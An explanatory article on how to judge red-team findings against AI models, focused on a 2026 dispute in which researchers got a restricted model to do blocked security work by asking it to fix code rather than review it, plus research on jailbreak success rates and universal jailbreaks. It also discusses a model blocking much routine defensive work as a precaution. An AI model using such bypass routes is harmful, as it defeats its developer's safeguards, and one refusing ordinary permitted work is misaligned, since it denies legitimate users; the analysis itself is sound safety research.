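# When eliciting an intended capability should not count as a safety failure

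## What a red-team finding is, and why security work is a hard case

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn its weaknesses before an enemy does. The term comes from military exercises and has long been used in computer security. AI developers now use it for tests in which people or other AI systems try to make a model do something its developer does not want, or something that would be dangerous if misused. A red-team finding is the tester's report of what they asked, what the model produced, and why the result is a concern.

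Companies build and sell AI models to do security work, such as finding flaws in code, and attackers want the same work done. People in the field call such a skill a dual-use capability. When a tester gets a model to show one, some experts see a safety failure and others see a product working as intended.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and bounties

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, check who a customer is before granting access, and monitor use for patterns of abuse. Several also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behavior,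 from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. It also acknowledges that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws to the owner instead of using or selling them. Its scope is the kinds of findings the owner accepts and pays for. Software companies have run bounties for years, and AI developers have started to accept jailbreak reports through the same channels. Anthropic opened a program for Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies.

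"Red teaming" can mean testing what a model can do or testing whether its safeguards hold. A report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists it as a method for both, and describes the capability tests as experts probing for offensive skill. Government testers in the United States and Britain tested safeguards when Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers. They found a range of weaknesses, and the company used the findings to strengthen the system. If they had instead counted how many software flaws the underlying model could find, people would still have called the work red teaming, but it would have measured the model's capability.

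### What security professionals do all day

Software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read, change or break things that should be out of reach. Much of security work consists of looking for these flaws. The software's owner will want to know whether a suspected flaw is real and how bad it is, so the researcher usually writes an exploit (code or a procedure that uses the flaw) and runs it on a copy of the software. Then someone writes a patch, and someone checks that it works.

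In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, describes the "find, fix, and test loop defenders run every day". The testing step closely links defense and offense, because the natural way to check a repair is to try to exploit the flaw again and confirm that the attempt fails. The same attempt may succeed on a machine that lacks the repair.

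Other professionals do penetration testing, which means attacking working systems with the owner's permission. They get in by unexpected routes, gain more privileges than their account should have, and move from one machine to the next. In its explanation of what Fable 5's classifiers block, Anthropic puts all of this in a "high-risk" category and, in the same passage, describes it as part of the profession's day-to-day work. The company distinguishes legitimate jobs from harmful ones by context, meaning who is doing the work and what permission they have.

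A model mostly lacks context. The text of a request seldom shows whether the person asking owns the code, and a stated purpose proves little because anyone can type one. The choice of tools also reveals little. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security advisory firm Irregular, cites Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Defenders and attackers both use them regularly, and only the operator's intention decides whether the result is good or bad. Irregular concludes that any refusal policy will block some legitimate work and let some harmful work through. Biology has the same problem, but Irregular considers it especially common in security.

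Some requests are still easy to judge. Working ransomware is far more useful to criminals than to anyone else, and Anthropic aims to block requests for it. Explaining a famous old vulnerability is harmless enough that the company aims never to block it. Finding a new flaw in code falls between these two cases.

### Four claims in one report

The headline "Researchers jailbreak AI model into finding security holes" would state or imply four things: that the model showed a skill, that someone bypassed a safeguard, that someone broke a written rule, and that someone got help in doing harm. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

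A benchmark run shows only a model's skill. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an Anthropic test built on 1,829 vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, running with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3% of them. Anthropic had ordered the test, the model had no safeguards to bypass, and the vulnerabilities were already public.

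A tester can also bypass a safeguard without eliciting any dangerous capability. Suppose a tester gets past a classifier and the model then confidently describes a security flaw that does not exist. The classifier let through something it should have stopped, but the model showed no skill and an attacker would gain nothing useful. Under Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest grade, "Informational", however clever the prompting was.

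A user can break a rule even if the model refuses the request. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, including those from security professionals whose identity it has checked. If a user announces a plan to extort a hospital and the model refuses to help, the user has broken that rule, although the model demonstrated no capability and the safeguard worked.

Help with harm is the claim people most readily assume follows from the others, but it too can be true without them. Suppose a volunteer asks a model to repair a flaw that is already on the project's list, and then publishes the repair. Attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a published patch and use it on people who have not yet updated. If that happens, the model's output has helped an attacker who never used the model. The volunteer bypassed nothing and broke no rule, and the model showed no skill beyond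 ordinary programming.

The four claims also need different evidence. A transcript can show that the model has the skill. To establish a bypass, a tester must also show that the safeguards were meant to stop that request and normally do. Judging a breach of the rules requires checking the rules themselves. A transcript is almost no help in establishing harm, which depends on what attackers could already do without the model and on what somebody did with the output.

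### One request in four settings

In a hypothetical case, someone who maintains a small library's website pastes the code for its room-booking form into an AI model and asks it to find the security flaw. The code has one, an ordinary mistake that a careful reviewer would notice. The wording of the request and the correct answer stay the same throughout what follows.

Before release, the developer gives the request to a test model with no safeguards running. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing at this stage as a way to learn a model's maximum capability. The model identifies the flaw, so the developer learns that it can. With harder code, that result might be alarming, and the company's own policy might then require stronger safeguards before launch. Even then, no safeguard would have failed, because none was running during the test.

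Now the librarian sends the request to a public model whose developer allows it. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for security users, customers need no special approval to have the company's generally available models review code and patch known issues. The model identifies the flaw and the librarian fixes it. A stranger with the same code could have asked the same question and received the same answer. Anyone who calls that a failure is objecting to the developer's policy, since the safeguards worked as the policy intended.

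A different public model might block the request as a precaution. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 blocked a large fraction of such requests. Anthropic considered it low-risk to find flaws that other tools can already find, but it blocked these requests to make sure of catching the dangerous ones, a practice it calls a safety margin. The blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may well find an ordinary flaw by itself. If the librarian instead rephrases the request until Fable answers, the librarian has bypassed a safeguard to get the same answer that the permissive model gave without a workaround. Most of the disagreement is about cases like this.

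Finally, the request can go to a model that only verified defenders may use, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic said it started with a small group to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

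Admission now has three tiers. An individual can apply for the lowest tier by proving their identity with a government document and describing their security work. The middle tier, which covers exploit development and authorized penetration testing, is open only to organizations. A company's in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest tier is for testing critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

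In this setting, the user was given access in order to find the flaw. Things can still go wrong for reasons that have little to do with prompting. An impostor may pass the identity check, or a verified user may use the model to attack a system without its owner's consent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials and that legitimate organizations have insiders who abuse their access. In either case, the transcript could look exactly like the librarian's.

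### The question and what hangs on it

A developer intends to offer a skill to some users in some settings, and a tester gets the model to show that skill. Under what conditions is the result evidence that the safety measures failed?

People hold four main views of what counts as a failure. Some count any bypass of a safeguard, whatever the model produced. Others count only a breach of the developer's written rules. A third group considers how much danger the model added beyond what attackers could already manage, and a fourth considers whether the person had permission to do this to this system. The table applies these views to the librarian who gets past a precautionary block, and to an attacker who asks a permissive public model about the library's code in order to break in.

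| What counts as a failure | Librarian rephrases past a block to check the library's own code | Intruder asks a permissive model about the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Any bypass | Failure | No failure |
| Breach of written rules | No failure, if the rules allow routine flaw-finding | Failure, if the rules forbid break-ins |
| Added danger | No failure, since ordinary tools find this flaw | No failure, for the same reason |
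| Lack of permission | No failure | Failure |

Applying the written rules leads to the same verdict here as asking whether the owner gave permission, but the two can lead to different verdicts. A security firm in Anthropic's verification program needs separate approval before using that access to work for clients. If it tests a client's network at the client's request without that approval, it has the owner's full permission but has still broken Anthropic's terms.

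No common standard settles which answer to use. Software flaws have a standard for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that for jailbreaks, developers have no agreed way to decide which findings are urgent, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic sells the models in question and gains if regulators treat fewer findings as serious, so it has an interest in where the line is drawn, but the lack of a standard is clear without relying on its account.

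Whether a finding is treated as a safety failure or as normal use of an intended capability can determine whether a product stays available. Anthropic cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls over a reported bypass. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the underlying research, told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

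Bounty payments and published safety scores also depend on it. A researcher who reports a bypass to a bounty program gets paid only if the finding falls within the program's scope. In the safeguard tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes, evaluators write some prompts that the model should refuse, some that call for a cautious answer and some that it should answer in full, then grade the responses against the developer's policy. If the evaluators moved the librarian's request from the prompts to answer to the prompts to refuse, the score would change even though the model was the same.

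Defenders are the people most directly affected by whether every bypass counts as a failure. If it does, the obvious remedy is to block more requests, and most of the people blocked are doing ordinary work. Moussouris argues that developers cannot remove the capability without making their models worse at fixing bugs. But blocks can be made more precise. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so professionals who do that work have to apply for Mythos.

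## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, the company's program for giving its strongest security models to defenders. Fable 5 went to the public, with a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. CyberScoop quoted Anthropic's launch-day warning that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. The safeguards did frustrate some users, and security workers were soon joking online about the basic defensive tasks that Fable would not do.

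A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and met no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days after the launch, says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had taken part in thousands of hours of red teaming, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

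Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two sides then quarreled over who could have access to Mythos. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecom customer when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

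### From Amazon to the White House

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get security help from Fable that its classifiers were supposed to block. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's reason for running the tests is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

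Herrera and Nolan, who spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, give the fullest account of what came next. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models were a concern, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

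Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, so the requirement also applied to non-citizens in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about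 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, three days after the launch.

The letter was a private notice to one company, a type the export regulations call an "is informed" letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

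### What the researchers did

Amazon does not appear to have published its researchers' report, and it has not confirmed that it ran the tests. Its spokespeople gave several outlets the same statement, saying that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The public knows about the report's contents only from Anthropic, from officials who described them in a sentence or two, and from Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic showed the report privately.

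Moussouris gives the most detail, in a post for her company, Luta Security. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security problems, and Fable declined. When they asked it to fix the code instead, Fable complied. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a request for repairs can also show an attacker where the code is weak, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

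*'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes a June 13 post in which Moussouris denied that the technique was a jailbreak and called it "Defense Oriented Prompting". She described it more frankly to the Washington Examiner the same day, saying the researchers were trying to get past Fable's guardrails so that the underlying Mythos model would find vulnerabilities (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). The resulting scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, a minimal exploit that shows a flaw is real. She added that the report discussed no new flaws in real code.

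Her two descriptions are consistent if the first is about the value of the output and the second is about what the researchers were attempting. But this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because Fable refused a request and the researchers got much the same information by asking differently. In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic itself calls the technique a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

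Anthropic's account changed during June. On June 12 it wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and did not mention exploit code. On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This was a significant omission from the first statement, because writing exploits is closer than finding known bugs to what the classifiers are meant to stop.

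Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree about who produced that code. She says people made the scripts from the model's output, by hand and in stages, while Anthropic attributes the demonstration to the model. They may be describing the same script, since people usually test a patch by trying the exploit against it. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work Fable did.

Officials gave a far more alarming account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos. Moussouris's account does not support the word "full". Mythos had become notable because it could find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help, and the tests she describes did not involve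 this. Officials may have had other evidence, since the five companies' findings are not public and a second researcher had separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on technology, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and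 would lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Sacks also rejected the argument that the bypass was minor. By his account, Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He was judging the bypass by the power of the model behind the safeguard, while Anthropic judged it by what the model had actually produced. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none of them surpassed the level Mythos had set. If that is the test, it hardly matters that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, since bypassing its safeguards would not give anyone access to Mythos.

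The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no further details. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

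Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who says Anthropic at first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to resolve it. Almost all of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, but the accounts may conflict partly because the two sides describe the demand differently. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, while the Anthropic side describes a demand to withdraw it within 90 minutes. Anthropic could have refused that demand and still been willing to fix the model. Fable did stay online until the letter came, and Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic announced a fix 18 days later, so if the deadline was real, withdrawal was probably the only way to meet it.

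Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The evidence behind the suspicion is not public. If the suspicion did contribute to the order, a better classifier on Fable would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

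A named official finally defended the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified before a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said other agencies had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of Commerce that tests AI models.

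### From impasse to return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal to restore both models and on a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

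Meanwhile, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had organized an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", from security professionals to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media dates it to Sunday, June 14. About 100 people had signed by the next day, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Adobe, and nearly 150 had signed by June 16. That day, Stamos complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

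The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled ordinary code review, which GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could also do. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

The letter is good evidence of what defenders do with these tools and how much they wanted them back. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon finding, because Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The claim that Mythos is nothing unique is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and with the signatories' own complaint that the government was taking the best capabilities away from defenders.

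The government first eased the restrictions on Friday, June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a new letter in which Lutnick reported "significant progress" and dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government could approve Mythos users by name but could not do that with the general public.

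Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) that most agencies had by then concluded that Fable could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. The shutdown had immediately frozen developers' automated jobs halfway through, and companies had rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

The government lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday, June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that doesn't specify which technical problem the talks had solved. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful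 new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's replication test

During the shutdown, Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to weaker models. It reported on June 30 that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable had found, and it named three: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the single exploit demonstration, it listed eight models, all of which produced the same result. Five were older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), and the others were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

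If the results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing on these tasks that a less capable model would not have supplied. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's models, so its success suggests that the exploit was easy. Kimi's success matters because American export controls cannot take a Chinese model away from anyone.

But Anthropic ran the comparison while it was negotiating to get its product back. In its announcement, it named the models but did not give success rates or the number of attempts, or say whether the weaker models got hints about where to look. Outsiders cannot repeat the test while the report stays private. Some independent opinion supports Anthropic's finding. The signatories of the open letter said from experience that other models could do this kind of code review, and Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that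 an ordinary Claude model had helped "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. Neither the signatories' experience nor the demonstration replicated what Amazon did.

Even a perfectly run version of the test would only compare weaker models with the output that Amazon's researchers happened to obtain on known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Models may have seen the known ones in training, since descriptions and patches for such flaws are often public. The government feared what Fable might do for someone who used the same technique on harder code. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on flaws that weaker models miss and see whether Fable finds them. Anthropic's announcement reports no such experiment. Its statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" fairly describes the results Anthropic and Moussouris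 have disclosed, but it does not establish the most that the technique could have achieved.

### The new classifier

Anthropic maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only the method in the Amazon report, not other ways of disguising the same request.

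Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. She seems to have been wrong about the first claim, at least for this one technique, but right about the second. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the fix mostly hinders programmers doing ordinary work. The company did not say how much the rate had risen, but it promised to refine the classifier.

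Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable and reproduced the exploit. For flaws that easy, someone who triggers the classifier may get much the same answer from the older model. The block helps only where Fable would have done better than Opus. Neither the Amazon report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, nor the replication test shows a case where it did.

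Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this judgment itself, so the only public account of it apparently comes from the company whose safeguards it tested. CAISI may not have had a choice. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that administration officials had told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

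If Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict accurately, it is awkward for Commerce, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order. CAISI is part of Commerce and, according to Kessler's testimony to Congress, assesses such risks. Commerce may have decided that one narrow gap in otherwise strong safeguards justified the controls, or CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, but Kessler's testimony does not show which.

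## The view that any bypass of a safeguard is a failure

On the strictest view of red-teaming, a safeguard has failed whenever a tester gets an answer it was meant to block, whatever the answer contains. The developer chose what to block, knew its model better than anyone, and probably cited the safeguards when it argued that the release was safe. People who hold this view object when a company says, after a tester has bypassed a safeguard, that it blocked the request only as a precaution.

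The rule is also easy to apply, because nobody has to work out what attackers could already do without the model.

### Why a minor result might still matter

Counting every bypass as a failure makes the most sense for a model like Claude Fable 5, because anyone who gets past its safeguards may be able to use the capabilities of the restricted Mythos 5. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaking reduced the abilities of the strongest Claude model they tested far less than those of the weakest. Criminals also want such access. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that one was selling an automated hacking tool that ran on jailbroken Claude models. The argument is weaker for a less capable model, because a bypass gives access to less.

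A tester also sees only a sample of what a technique can do, because most techniques come in many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how much a tester misses by reporting only one. Across two families of techniques and three models, the share of requests unlocked by even the best single version was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share unlocked by at least one of the tested versions. That is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result from one attempt, such as the Amazon finding in June. But the gap measures only how many more requests were unlocked, and the additional answers may all be as harmless as the first.

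Developers also have an interest in the verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two safety researchers, complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that AI companies grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by private rules. The companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate findings as less serious. They may also fear that a written record of a serious flaw would help someone sue them. US officials had a similar complaint in June, and *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who wrote that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles".

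This is a good argument against letting developers grade their own failures, but it doesn't show that every bypass deserves the same grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't conclude that either. They want developers to publish how they grade failures and, eventually, an independent body to apply a common set of rules.

### Attack success rates

Researchers' standard measure, the attack success rate, counts any successful jailbreak as a safety failure. It is the share of test requests for which a jailbreak gets an answer that a judge marks as a success. The judge can be a person, another AI model or a simple keyword search. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests.

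Suppose a tester sends the same ten requests to two models, and both normally refuse all ten. With a jailbreak, Model A answers four of them, and each answer explains a type of security flaw that any textbook covers. Model B also answers four, and three of its answers are just as tame, but the fourth is a working exploit for unpatched hospital software. Both models have an attack success rate of 40%. If Model B's developer then blocks one of the tame answers, the rate falls to 30% and Model B looks safer than Model A, although the exploit is still available.

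*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of AI agents using a defense called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can tell it from instructions. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of test runs with the worst outcomes, in which the agent expanded its privileges or chained actions into an escalating attack, rose from one to three. Three runs are too few to show that the defense made things worse, but anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed them.

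An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% under a keyword search that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The same attack's rate was 2.7% under an AI judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read 50 of one model's responses, 31 neither refused nor helped, but only repeated the request in another language.

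Testers can also raise the success rate by trying more often. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge. The effect of repeated attempts makes many published comparisons between attacks unreliable. The successes are still real, since attackers can also ask again, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model that refuses once may give unsafe answers on later tries.

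Some of the requests in these tests are not harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at the ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, with seven borderline and two plainly fine. A model that gives a useful answer to the last two gets a worse safety score.

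MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has started to grade the content of models' answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a score from 0 to 2 for how much it would help someone do harm, and in most categories another for how far it treats the harm as acceptable. The benchmark then converts the scores to a yes or no, so the headline result omits most of the detail. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they rejected anything that looked like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues recommend reading such scores alongside measures of capability, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

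Counting bypasses can also penalize a cautious developer. Suppose one company blocks ten dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, 90 that are probably harmless. Its rival blocks only the ten dangerous ones. A tester bypasses 20 of the first company's blocks, all on probably harmless requests, and two of the rival's. The attack success rate is 20% for both companies, and the first has ten times as many failures, but only the rival's model gave dangerous help. The first company could reduce its count to zero by no longer blocking the 90 probably harmless requests.

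Someone who favors strict counting can reasonably reply that the company blocks those 90 requests because it can't reliably tell them from dangerous ones, so a technique that gets past the precautionary blocks may also get past the blocks on dangerous ones. Whether it usually does is a factual question.

### Does a small bypass predict a large one?

The most relevant evidence comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In an AI Frontiers essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the source of that claim, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, co-wrote it.

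The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer combined them at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

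| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The counts for the two weaker models may be too low, since the automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a check of 600 responses, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would add to what an attacker already had. They tested only chat, with no tools or multi-step tasks, and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Those omissions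 matter for the two zeros. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Some of the results support the strict view. Against the two weaker models, random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively. So if crude attacks often succeed against a model, a skilled attacker will probably do much better.

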